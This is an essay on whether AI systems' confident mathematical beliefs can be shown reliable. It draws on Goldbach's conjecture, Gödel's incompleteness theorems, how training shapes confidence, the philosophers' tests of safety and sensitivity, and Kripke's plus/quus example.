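# Whether AI systems' confident mathematical beliefs can be shown reliable

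## What it means for an AI system to believe a mathematical claim

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. People ask them all kinds of mathematical questions, from sums, logic puzzles and homework to problems that professional mathematicians have not solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked the leading systems because they could not multiply numbers consistently. By late 2026, AI systems working alone or with human partners had solved dozens of open problems.

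A strong record on hard problems is not enough to judge how far to trust an AI system's next answer. These systems state wrong answers as fluently as right ones, sometimes on questions whose answers nobody can look up. A method of forming beliefs is reliable if it gives mostly true answers over a stated range of questions. Testing whether an AI system's method is reliable requires a way to check its answers, and the available checks differ enormously from one mathematical claim to the next.

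### Three claims and how to check them

Suppose a system asserts each of these with equal confidence:

- 48 + 76 = 124.
- Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.
- The axioms of arithmetic are consistent.

Anyone can check the sum with a pencil. Eight and six make 14, so the last digit is 4, with 1 to carry; four, seven and the carried 1 make 12. A second person or a pocket calculator can repeat the work, and once two independent calculations agree, very little doubt remains.

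The claim about even numbers is Goldbach's conjecture, which the mathematician Christian Goldbach raised in 1742. A prime is a number above 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. Single cases are easy. The blog Explaining Science (2019) lists six ways to split 100, among them 3 + 97 and 47 + 53. (The list once included 7 + 93 and 13 + 87 as well, until a reader pointed out that 93 and 87 are not prime.)

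Computers can check such cases quickly. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture*, describes a program that subtracts small primes from an even number, in ascending order, until the remainder is also prime. In a sample of a million even numbers just above 10<sup>12</sup>, the program averaged about 15 attempts per number. One graphics card covered every even number up to 10<sup>13</sup> in 54 minutes. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi set the record of 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> with clusters of computers over several years. Even this sort of checking can go wrong. Llorente-Saguer had to correct two defects in how the program's parallel parts shared their work, and then ran the whole range again.

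No run of this kind reaches every even number, and patterns in the primes can hold over a huge range of numbers before they break. For example, a standard formula called the logarithmic integral, or li, estimates how many primes lie below a given number. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and li overshoots by about 130. It overshoots everywhere up to 10<sup>19</sup>, yet mathematicians have proved that it falls short somewhere near 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup>. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* traces this result to work by Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen.

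There are better reasons than case-checking to expect Goldbach's conjecture to hold. A number near n has a roughly 1 in ln n chance of being prime, so a large even n should be the sum of two primes in about n / (2 (ln n)²) ways. For n near 10<sup>12</sup>, that crude estimate gives over 600 million. It assumes that the chances of the two numbers being prime are independent, which is not quite true, and in any case it shows only that a counterexample would be surprising. Leonhard Euler, the leading mathematician of Goldbach's day, considered the conjecture "a completely certain theorem, although I cannot prove it" (translation quoted from Explaining Science). It remained unproved in November 2026, and the problem list from a workshop sponsored by the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) includes it among the big problems that seem out of reach of current methods. An AI system that confidently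 asserts the conjecture is, at best, in roughly the same position as Euler, who was certain of it but had no proof.

Consistency is harder to grasp. A set of axioms is consistent if nobody could ever derive both a statement and its negation from it. Listing derivations for years without finding a contradiction would provide the same limited kind of evidence as the checked cases of Goldbach's conjecture. To see what else can support a claim of consistency, one needs to know what a derivation is.

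### Axioms, proof and truth

An axiom is a statement that a theory takes as a starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as axioms together with rules of inference, where a mechanical procedure can decide whether any given statement is an axiom and whether any given step obeys the rules. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A program can therefore check a proof line by line without understanding what the symbols mean.

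Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, has a few axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The two axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Applying the second axiom 76 times to 48 + 76, and then the first once, gives 48 with 1 added 76 times, which is 124. So 48 + 76 = 124 has a formal proof, though a long one.

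In logic, a "model" of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms hold. This sense of the word is unrelated to language models. The standard model of Peano arithmetic contains only the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Other structures satisfy the same axioms, which makes it harder to determine what an AI system means by its symbols. An arithmetical statement is true if it holds in the standard model. It is provable from a chosen set of axioms if a formal proof from them exists.

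If the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, then whatever is provable is true. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the converse fails. He proved that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove (the first incompleteness theorem), and that no such system can prove its own consistency (the second).

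The first incompleteness theorem concerns what can be derived within a particular formal system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it does not show, as people often think, that some truths cannot be proved at all. Any statement that one system leaves open can be proved in another, such as one that adopts the statement as an axiom. But some arithmetical truths cannot be proved even from the axioms of set theory that suffice for all ordinary mathematics, and proving them would require methods that mathematicians do not now regard as conclusive. Arithmetic with addition alone, however, is complete, and a mechanical procedure can settle every statement in it, including 48 + 76 = 124.

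Goldbach's conjecture shows how a mathematical claim could be true but not provable from a given set of axioms. If the conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and Peano arithmetic can prove this by a finite calculation. So if Peano arithmetic cannot disprove the conjecture, the conjecture is true, whether or not it can be proved from those axioms.

If the Peano axioms are consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that they cannot prove their own consistency. Such a proof would be weak evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement of its own consistency. Mathematicians have other grounds for believing that the axioms are consistent. The simplest is that the ordinary whole numbers satisfy them, and contradictory axioms have no model. This persuades anyone who is already sure of having a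 clear idea of the whole numbers. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave a more explicit argument. He assigned to every proof in Peano arithmetic an ordinal, a kind of number that continues past the finite ones, and showed that a proof of a contradiction could be simplified endlessly, with a smaller ordinal at each step. Ordinals cannot decrease for ever, so no such proof exists. This argument relies on a principle about ordinals that Peano arithmetic cannot itself prove. Belief in the consistency of arithmetic therefore rests on a further assumption, which a sceptic can always question.

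### What training rewards

An AI system can come to assert the three claims without relying on any of these grounds. A neural network consists of many simple calculating units, and the connections between them carry adjustable numbers called weights. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) describes the general training procedure. The network produces an output, a loss function measures how far that output is from the expected one, and the backpropagation algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the error. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

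In the main phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in existing text. It assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and its loss is −ln p. Over many texts, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the passages containing "48 + 76 =" continue with the correct answer, 124, and 5% with 114. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of about 0.20. A model that assigns them 0.999 and 0.001 has a higher average loss, about 0.35, so training favours the model that reproduces the errors.

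The harm is slight with sums, because most people who write them down get them right, but it is greater with Goldbach's conjecture. In the comments below the article in Explaining Science, several readers announce or recommend proofs of the conjecture, and one later withdraws the recommendation. A network trained on such a page lowers its loss by predicting the comments, just as it does by predicting the article.

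Developers usually add a phase of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The system writes many attempts at a problem. A program compares each final answer with a stored key, or sends a formal proof to a proof checker, and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more likely. This is much closer to rewarding truth, because when the key is correct, an answer to a question in the set passes exactly when it is right.

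However, they coincide only there. An attempt with faulty reasoning gets full reward if its final number happens to match the key, and so does an attempt that matches an error in the key. With formal proofs, any proof that the checker accepts is rewarded, even if the formal statement differs from the intended claim. An open problem has no key, so this kind of training never directly corrects what a system asserts about Goldbach's conjecture. Those assertions come from the training text and from habits that were rewarded on other problems. The habits may be excellent, but the training signal alone does not guarantee that they are.

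### Belief and confidence in a network

"The system believes that 48 + 76 = 124" can mean at least three things. It may mean that the system has asserted the sentence, which is easy to establish but of little value, since the system may answer a slightly different question differently. It may describe a disposition: the system still answers 124 when the two numbers are swapped, answers 76 when asked what to add to 48 to reach 124, and uses the right total when it writes a program or works out a bill. Or it may describe an internal representation, a pattern in the network's activity that corresponds to the claim being true and helps produce the answers.

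These senses of belief can diverge. For example, a system may give in to a user who insists on 114 and still use 124 in its next calculation. The dispositional sense is the most useful for questions of reliability, because people rely on what a system will say and do across many situations. In this sense, an AI system believes a claim if it consistently asserts or acts on it, however the question is asked. Calling this a belief implies nothing about whether the system is conscious.

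Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to a claim. Researchers can measure it by asking the system to state a percentage, by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, or by reading a probability from the network's internal state. These methods may give different results. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) treats belief itself as a degree of confidence, following Bayesian epistemology, which studies how such degrees should respond to evidence.

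Kim and colleagues' results provide one argument against saying that AI systems have beliefs. Irrelevant evidence should not change a degree of belief. But when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was given a passage that belonged to a different question, its average stated confidence on school science questions fell from 0.85 to 0.71. If a belief is a state that responds to evidence in roughly the right way, the stated confidence was not measuring a belief. However, irrelevant material also sways people, and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs. The finding also concerns systems that are now several generations old.

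Hila makes a separate point, which concerns knowledge more than belief. People with reflective knowledge, on this account, have access to the reasons for what they know, whereas a language model passes on, fairly reliably, information that other people have already justified. That describes most of what such systems did in 2024, but not a system that helps find a new proof, because nobody had worked out the justification beforehand. Defining belief as stable assertion does not settle whether such a system grasps the reasons it writes down.

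Role play raises a further difficulty. A language model can write as a careful logician or as a crank with equal ease, so perhaps its assertions belong to a character and not to any believer. The requirement of stability partly addresses this, since a claim that changes with the character does not count as a belief. But the requirement does not exclude very simple devices. A calculator that treats 48 + 76 and 76 + 48 alike comes close to qualifying as a believer, and some readers will therefore want a richer notion of belief. That choice matters little for reliability, because one can ask how often a calculator is right without settling whether it has a mind.

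### Three separate questions

Three questions about a belief are easy to confuse: which claim the system believes, whether that claim is true, and whether the method that produced the belief could easily have gone wrong.

It can be unclear which claim a system believes. A system that asserts Goldbach's conjecture may behave as though every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, or only as though mathematicians expect this to be true. The two behaviors differ when someone asks the system to use the conjecture as a step in a proof. The same problem arises even with addition, because correct answers on all the small cases are consistent with more than one rule for large numbers.

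Accuracy measures the truth of a system's answers as the share that are correct on a stated set of questions. Calibration compares that share with the system's confidence. A calibrated system is right on about 90% of the questions where it reports 90% confidence. A system can be highly confident and have very low accuracy. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 200 school-level arithmetic word problems without any worked explanation. It reported an average confidence of 0.92 and got 24% right. When it was given a correct explanation, its average confidence was 0.99 and it got 97% right.

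A belief can be true by luck. A system that answers "true" whenever a famous pattern has survived many checks may well be right about Goldbach's conjecture, but the same habit would have led it to assert the false claim that li(x) always exceeds the number of primes up to x. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given the method that formed it (the term has no connection with "AI safety"). A belief is sensitive if the system would not have held it had it been false. If Goldbach's conjecture first failed at some number far beyond every computer search, the training text would presumably be the same, and the system would still assert the conjecture. Philosophers disagree about whether "had it been false" makes sense for a mathematical truth, which could not have been otherwise.

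A checked proof lets people accept a claim without knowing how reliable the system's beliefs are. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every deduction. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) contrasts Claude, which can make mistakes like any language model, with Lean, which tests whether each step follows. The next day, the Lean community confirmed that the proof was valid, relied on no additional unproven assumptions, and proved the original hypothesis. Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments, but nobody needs to understand them all to accept the result. If the same model also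 asserts Goldbach's conjecture without a proof, Lean has nothing to check, and a reader has to ask how good the model's judgement is.

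## Philosophers' tests for reliable mathematical belief

Philosophers have long asked how reliable human mathematical judgement is, and why. Mathematicians agree on many claims, and nearly everyone assumes that most of these are true. This success is hard to explain because numbers, unlike rain or furniture, do not seem to affect anyone.

### The Benacerraf–Field challenge

The difficulty is greatest for platonists, who think that mathematical objects such as numbers exist, have no location and cause nothing (Liggins 2006, *Is there a good epistemological argument against platonism?*). In 1973 Paul Benacerraf argued that this view makes mathematical knowledge mysterious. He favoured a causal theory of knowledge, on which a person can know a claim only if some causal relation links the person to the things the claim is about. Someone who sees rain wet a window is causally linked to the rain,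 but nothing comparable links anybody to the number 97.

Clarke-Doane (2016) argues in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* that this version of the problem is no longer very persuasive. Alvin Goldman, who devised the causal theory, meant it only for empirical knowledge. The theory also has trouble accounting for knowledge of general truths and of events far away in space and time, and almost all philosophers have since dropped it.

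Hartry Field restated the problem in 1989 without relying on any theory of knowledge. He grants, for the sake of argument, that numbers exist, that standard mathematics is true of them, and that people have some reason to believe it. He then asks how people's beliefs come to match these remote facts so well. Field argues that if the match appears impossible in principle to explain, that tends to undermine the beliefs. The demand is fairly modest. People reasonably trusted their eyes long before anyone knew how vision works, and today's explanation of vision assumes that scientists can see their instruments. Field would likewise accept an explanation of mathematical belief that assumes mathematics.

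Giving reasons to believe in mathematics would not answer Field, because it would not explain why mathematical beliefs are reliable. For example, physics and biology use arithmetic throughout, so evidence for them may also be evidence for arithmetic and might justify believing it. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, separates justifying beliefs from explaining their reliability with an example about evolution. A creature that believes 1 + 1 = 0 seems more likely to be eaten when there is one lion to its left and another to its right, so perhaps people believe that 1 + 1 = 2 because it is true. Clarke-Doane replies that the useful fact is about lions. If exactly one lion is on the left, exactly one is on the right and none is in both places, then there are exactly two, and a logician can state this without referring to numbers.

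Even if the evolutionary explanation did need arithmetic, that would not show that the beliefs are true by more than coincidence. Every logical truth follows from every explanation, so by this standard all true logical beliefs would be reliable, no matter how people came to hold them. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, give the example of someone who accepts a logical truth from an authority who decided the matter by flipping a coin.

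The same distinction applies to an AI system's exam record, which gives a user some reason to accept the next answer but does not explain why the system does well.

### Sensitivity and safety

One way to make "no coincidence" precise is to consider what would have happened in other circumstances. Clarke-Doane and Baras define sensitivity and safety relative to the method that a person used to form the belief:

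- A belief that P is sensitive if, had P been false, the person would not still have believed P by that method.
- A belief that P is safe if the person could not easily have had a false belief about whether P by that method.

Philosophers usually describe such alternatives as possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On the standard account, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds in the nearest worlds where A holds, meaning those most like the actual world. If A holds in no possible world, the sentence automatically counts as true.

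Sensitivity is useless as a test of mathematical beliefs because every true one passes it. On the usual view, there is no possible world in which 97 is not prime, so "Had 97 not been prime, she would not have believed that it was" is true of everyone who believes 97 is prime, including someone who got the idea from a dream. Clarke-Doane quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who called believing a necessary truth "an infallible method of being right".

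Safety, which requires that a person could not easily have been wrong, is a more useful test. A belief can be unsafe because the facts could easily have been different, or because the person could easily have believed something else. Mathematical facts could not have been different, so a mathematical belief can be unsafe only in the second way. This test still misses some bad methods. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine someone who works out tips with unreliable rules that happen to give the right answer, $2.00, for 20% of $9.98. The rules always give the same answer to that question, so the person could not easily have got it wrong, but they were right only because the bill happened to be $9.98. Clarke-Doane and Baras therefore follow Timothy Williamson and widen the definition, so that a belief that P is safe only if the same method could not easily have produced a false belief about any question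 similar enough to P.

Two ways of deciding whether 97 is prime show the difference. One is trial division. A composite number always has a prime divisor no larger than its square root, because two factors larger than the root would have a product larger than the number. The square root of 97 is a little under 10, so it is enough to divide by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The remainders are 1, 1, 2 and 6, so 97 is prime. The same procedure shows that 91 is composite, since it equals 7 × 13.

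The other way is to go by appearance and call a number prime if it is odd, does not end in 5, and has digits that do not add up to a multiple of 3. The number 97 passes, since 9 + 7 = 16, but so does 91, which is not prime, since 9 + 1 = 10. Someone who uses this rule has a true belief about 97 and would reach the same verdict every time. But the belief is unsafe, because the rule would have given a false answer if the question had been about 91.

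The appearance rule is trial division that stops at 5. It agrees with the full procedure on every number from 6 to 48, so the two can't be distinguished by testing numbers in that range. The rule is an example of a deviant function, one that matches the intended function on every case seen so far but differs elsewhere.

Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss a similar case. Jan relies on a computer to find out which numbers are prime, then learns that the machine was stuck on "prime" for its last ten answers. All ten numbers happen to be prime. They could not have been composite, and the stuck machine could not have answered differently. Jan should still stop relying on those answers, because Jan could easily have typed in a composite number.

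### Whether the challenge survives

Clarke-Doane argues that no reading of Field's demand makes it both impossible to meet and damaging to mathematical belief. If Field wants sensitivity, true mathematical beliefs have it trivially. He could insist that people would have believed the same arithmetic even if, impossibly, the numbers had been different. But people would also still have believed in cars if, impossibly, atoms arranged in the shape of a car had not formed a car, and that is hardly a reason to doubt that cars exist.

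If Field is asking for safety, it may be possible to meet that demand. Perhaps evolution made people's core mathematical beliefs inevitable, and the rest of mathematics is the best way of systematising that core. Clarke-Doane admits this is speculative. Evolution more clearly explains beliefs about the quantities and shapes of nearby things than beliefs about pure numbers.

Some philosophers still feel that a match between belief and fact would be a massive coincidence. Clarke-Doane replies that the match would be likely. If p is a necessary truth, its probability is 1, and if people were more or less bound to believe p, the probability that they believe it is close to 1. The probability that p is true and people believe it is then also close to 1.

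These replies rest on a general principle that Clarke-Doane calls Modal Security. Evidence undermines a belief when it takes away the grounds for the belief without being direct evidence that the belief is false. According to Modal Security, evidence can do this only by giving a reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. Suppose someone learns that they have taken a pill that causes random beliefs about some subject. This undermines those beliefs because it shows that they could easily have believed the opposite. If the principle is right, and Field's argument gives no reason to doubt either property, then the argument cannot undermine mathematical beliefs.

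Many critics think a belief is undermined once it turns out to have no connection with the facts, even if it is safe. To test this, Clarke-Doane and Baras describe Aya, who gets her beliefs about primes from a computer that gives the same correct answers in every possible world. Aya then learns that the computer has been generating numbers at random. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that the story barely makes sense, since a device that could never have given different outputs is not random in any familiar way. They add that if Aya's method is "trust a random number generator", it could easily go wrong in other cases. This is a fair answer, but it depends on how one describes her method, and they concede that nobody has a settled way to do that, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem.

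Liggins (2018), in *The Reality of Field's Epistemological Challenge to Platonism*, objects that Clarke-Doane's argument relies on a misunderstanding of Field's challenge. Field did say that he could drop talk of the mathematical facts being different, because the actual correlation between belief and truth would still need an explanation. Clarke-Doane responds that the lack of an explanation would be no reason to abandon beliefs that were nearly guaranteed to be true.

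A different reply keeps the test of sensitivity but applies it to the possibilities that a person has not ruled out with complete certainty. The number 97 could not have been composite, but someone who is less than completely certain of this can still consider what they would believe if it turned out to be. Mathematical beliefs then no longer pass the test automatically. This fits ordinary talk about calculations quite well. A programmer can sensibly say that if 2<sup>61</sup> − 1 had turned out to be composite, the primality test would have shown it. By contrast, an AI system that asserts Goldbach's conjecture only because of its training text has an insensitive belief. It is much less clear what to say about the axioms, which nobody arrives at by calculation.

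Philosophers still debate Field's objection. They often describe it as forceful and as needing no controversial theory of knowledge. *Neutrality and Force in Field's Epistemological Objection to Platonism* (2024) argues that no existing version has both virtues.

Even if Clarke-Doane is right, the defence does little to show that AI systems' mathematical beliefs are reliable. It starts from Field's concession that people's mathematical beliefs are true and have some justification. Clarke-Doane points out that a theologian could defend unshakeable beliefs about God in the same way. With an AI system, the question is whether the beliefs are true, and a system could be bound to give a particular answer even if that answer were wrong.

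### Pluralism

Some philosophers try to show that mathematical beliefs are safe by appealing to mathematical pluralism, roughly the view that almost every consistent mathematical theory is true of something. If pluralism is right, false mathematical beliefs are much harder to have. Geometry is the usual example. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a point outside a given line is parallel to it, but in other geometries this is false. Pluralists regard all these geometries as true, about different kinds of points and lines.

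The same treatment might work for sets. One form of the axiom of choice states that every set has a well-ordering, an arrangement in which each non-empty part has a first member. A mathematician who accepts this might have rejected it if they had gone to a different graduate school. If there is only one universe of sets, one of the two beliefs is false, so the mathematician's belief looks unsafe. If there are many universes, each belief could be true of a different one.

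Smith argues in *Safety and Pluralism in Mathematics* that this does not follow. Pluralism is a claim about what exists, while safety also depends on what people believe. An expert might reject both pluralism and the axiom of choice. Knowing that pluralists would reinterpret the rejection as a truth about some other kind of set, the expert might insist on denying the axiom about the same sets its supporters have in mind. Taken at face value, that denial is false even if pluralism is true. Many people who accept the axiom could easily have become such an expert, so they could easily have had a false belief about it.

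To block this argument, a pluralist needs a strong theory of interpretation, on which nobody who fully understands an acceptable mathematical theory could deny it, or even refuse to believe it, whatever they sincerely said. Smith finds it implausible that experts who sincerely reject such a theory are always wrong about their own beliefs. The pluralist might reply that the imagined expert uses a different method, but Smith doubts that anyone can show this, since both sides weigh how plausible various arguments seem. One consequence of the argument is that expertise makes beliefs about foundations less stable, because someone who understands the alternatives could more easily have adopted one of them.

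Pluralism would not help much with arithmetic anyway. Smith explains that Clarke-Doane limits the view to theories that are arithmetically sound, meaning they imply nothing false about the ordinary whole numbers. This rules out a theory on which 91 is prime. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it also rules out any theory that denies the conjecture, even a consistent one. So most mathematical questions people ask AI systems have a single right answer, whether or not pluralism is true.

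### Nearby cases for a trained system

Philosophers who write about AI often start from process reliabilism, Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies the theory to the outputs of algorithms. For Durán, an algorithm is reliable if it tends to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, and a good test score is not enough to establish this. He gives the example of a network that sorted identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" and scored 0.954 on a standard measure. Durán denies that this score justified anyone in believing that a person was a criminal. Such beliefs would need support from outside the algorithm, including formal methods, expert knowledge and sound scientific practice.

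Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that even reliability is not enough for trust. Users must also be in a position to know that the outputs are correct, and on this view knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been wrong. One example is a network that learned to detect Covid-19 from chest x-rays. The positive and negative images came from different collections, and the network relied partly on the space above the patient's shoulders. Its correct diagnosis of a healthy patient could easily have been wrong if the patient had been positioned differently.

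A system can also be highly accurate just because one answer is much more common than the other. Vandenburgh notes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a system that almost never reports it will usually be right. Similarly, only about one number in 28 near 10<sup>12</sup> is prime, so a program that labels every such number "composite" is right about 96% of the time without doing any arithmetic.

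Neither Durán nor Vandenburgh works out what safety requires of a language model answering mathematical questions, so applying the test to one takes some extrapolation. Much depends on which changes could easily have happened without altering the method.

Chance in producing an answer is the clearest candidate. Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so a second run with a different random seed may reach a different conclusion. If a system gets a question right in only 80% of runs, a correct answer from one run could easily have been wrong. Taking the majority answer from three independent runs raises the accuracy to about 90%. But if every run relies on the appearance rule, all three will wrongly call 91 prime.

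Ordinary changes of wording should count as well, since a user could easily have phrased the question another way. Wording designed to mislead is a harder case. Vandenburgh argues that hostile inputs matter for safety only where someone is reasonably likely to supply them, just as the mere possibility of a convincing liar does not stop people from learning from each other. By that standard, a trick prompt counts against an answer's safety if users often try to push the system into errors, but not if nobody is likely to write it.

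Whether changes to training count is less straightforward, because it depends on how the method is defined. Developers could have started the network from different random weights or used slightly different text, and the result might have made different mistakes. These possibilities are irrelevant if the method is "ask this particular network", since they involve another network, but they count if it is "train a network by this recipe and ask it". A user who relies on one fixed model mostly needs the narrower method to be safe, while a company that claims its training recipe yields networks that are reliable at mathematics also needs the broader one to be safe.

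A neighbouring problem matters whichever description one chooses. The 91 case involves the same system, wording and kind of question, with one digit changed. Experimenters can test such cases by changing the numbers in a problem and checking whether the answers remain correct.

Vandenburgh shows why comparing inputs fails as a measure of nearness for images. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but is a small change in the world. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's x-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, the copy and its original would be identical, but the situations would be very different. Text has the same problem. Two phrasings of one sum may share few words, while "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 97 prime?" differ by one character and have opposite answers.

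Nearness also depends on where people use the system. In Vandenburgh's example, a detector that mistakes SARS for Covid gives safe diagnoses where SARS is very rare and unsafe ones where it is common. Likewise, the appearance rule is safe in a classroom where only numbers from 6 to 48 come up. Once the teacher moves to larger numbers, the same rule gives unsafe beliefs, including true ones.

A system can be safe even if irrelevant information affects its calculations. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is also 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0; when x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. So y can affect the calculation but never the answer. Odd-looking steps inside a network are therefore only a warning sign.

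### Over what range to measure reliability

A percentage of correct answers means little without a range of questions. The appearance rule for primes makes this easy to see:

| Questions counted | Share the rule gets right |
|---|---|
| All two-digit numbers | 87 of 90 (97%) |
| Two-digit numbers it calls prime | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Numbers from 90 to 99 it calls prime | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Three-digit numbers it calls prime | 143 of 240 (60%) |
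| Numbers near 10<sup>12</sup> it calls prime | about 14% |

Someone deciding how far to trust the verdict that 97 is prime could defend several of these figures. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, addresses this problem for people who simply believe what an AI system tells them. Almost every such system is unreliable over all possible inputs. In one experiment Buijsman cites, image classifiers that recognised vehicles perfectly in typical positions misclassified 97% of possible poses. Yet Buijsman thinks people can be justified in believing these systems about ordinary inputs, so the relevant range must be smaller.

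However, the range must not be chosen to fit the successes. Buijsman borrows the philosopher Jack Lyons's example of someone who multiplies two numbers by adding them. For positive whole numbers, this works only for 2 × 2. The method would be perfectly reliable if it were described as "adding in order to multiply 2 by 2", but describing methods this way would make any method reliable when the resulting belief is true and unreliable when it is false. Buijsman proposes setting the range by the content of the belief and by how similar the inputs are to the actual one.

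This proposal favours the rows of the table that count only verdicts of "prime" for numbers roughly the size of 97. The 97% in the first row is too generous because it includes all the even numbers, which the rule easily dismisses. Counting two-digit numbers seems reasonable, but counting only numbers not divisible by 7 would be cheating. There is still no exact answer, because the two-digit range gives 88%, the nineties give 50%, and neither range is obviously the right one. For a neural network, it is even less clear which problems are similar, since difficulty might depend on the length of the numbers, how many digits have to be carried, or something nobody has noticed.

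### What human mathematics explains

The obvious explanation for a language model getting familiar sums right is that people worked them out correctly and wrote down the results, and training made the network likely to reproduce them. This explains why the model's answers match what people believe, but not why people's beliefs match the mathematical facts. For beliefs a model inherits from people, Field's question therefore becomes a question about why people's beliefs are reliable.

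The evolutionary answer does not apply directly to language models, since they did not evolve under threat from predators. Even if people's core beliefs are safe, a model's copies of them are safe only if the copying is dependable. Errors in the training text, or a tendency to give popular answers to unusual questions, could easily make the copies false. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe a similar chain in which someone believes Abe because Ben vouched for him, and then learns that Ben is unreliable. That news undermines the belief, although it is not directly about Abe.

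Copying also cannot explain correct answers that appear in no text. There are nearly 10<sup>60</sup> ordered pairs of 30-digit numbers, so a model that can add any such pair must be carrying out some procedure. An explanation of its reliability has to identify that procedure and show that it works for other numbers of the same length. Training with automatically checked answers can help explain how the model acquired the procedure, because attempts were rewarded only when they matched a separate calculation. People wrote the checking program and chose the rules of arithmetic it follows, so Field's question then applies to those rules rather than to each sum separately.

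## Whether training can fix what a system means by its symbols

Any explanation of how a network came to add 30-digit numbers assumes that it learned addition. But it may have learned a function that agrees with addition on every sum anyone has checked and differs somewhere else. Even if it gets every sum right, its training may not determine whether its claims about "every number" concern 0, 1, 2 and so on, or some larger structure that obeys the same axioms. Philosophers raised both doubts about people long before language models existed.

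### Plus and quus

The best-known deviant function comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) retells the example. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic objects that they should have said 5, because until now they have used "plus" for a different function, quus:

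- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

56 quus 56 is 112, but 56 quus 57 is 5. There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 57, and addition and quus agree on all of them. Someone who had worked through every pair without a mistake would have given the same answers as someone using quus. Further practice does not help, because the sceptic can always raise the threshold above the numbers practised.

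The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the dispute is about language, and specifically about which fact about a person makes it true that their word "plus" stood for addition. Kripke considers at least ten candidates and rejects them all. The person may remember a general instruction, such as "count the two heaps together", but the word "count" could have a deviant meaning too. The person may be disposed to answer with the sum, but nobody has any disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so the sceptic can suppose that "plus" stood for a function that differs from addition only for those numbers. A disposition also determines only what someone will say, and a person who tends to forget to carry does not thereby mean something by "plus" that makes the wrong totals right.

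### Deviant functions in trained systems

Kripke asks what meaning consists in. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, use his example to ask about evidence, without assuming that language models follow any rules. A random number generator might happen to print 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. The sequence fits "add 2", but that is no reason to expect 16 next. Training data are finite, and any finite set of examples is compatible with any output in a new case.

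Tanswell and Berg allow that a system may score 100% on every test. It could still deviate from ordinary addition for totals larger than any that mathematicians have used, or only in a particular context, such as writing 2 + 2 = 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it writes 5. They conclude that past reliability cannot exclude a deviation in the next case, and that accepting a proof on a system's word never gives properly mathematical justification.

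That last phrase sets a high standard, which they illustrate with the Miller–Rabin test. This quick procedure uses random choices to try to show that a number is composite. A composite number passes one round with a probability of at most 1/4, so it passes 20 independent rounds with a probability below one in a trillion. Mathematicians still do not regard passing the test as proof that a number is prime. Tanswell and Berg accept that people could become almost completely certain that a system had not deviated, but they think this would be the kind of certainty the Miller–Rabin test gives. Their argument therefore leaves room for reliable beliefs.

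People also learn from finitely many examples, so one could object that a human mathematician might be using quus too. Tanswell and Berg answer that there is good reason to think language models in particular could deviate, given how the technology works and how it has behaved. A sceptic, by contrast, uses the bare possibility of error to attack all knowledge. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience suggests that they rarely extrapolate in deviant ways and that others can easily correct them when they do. Tanswell and Berg compare language models to an alien intelligence, with no such common ground. They add that the difference is even greater if people do not acquire concepts by extrapolating from examples at all.

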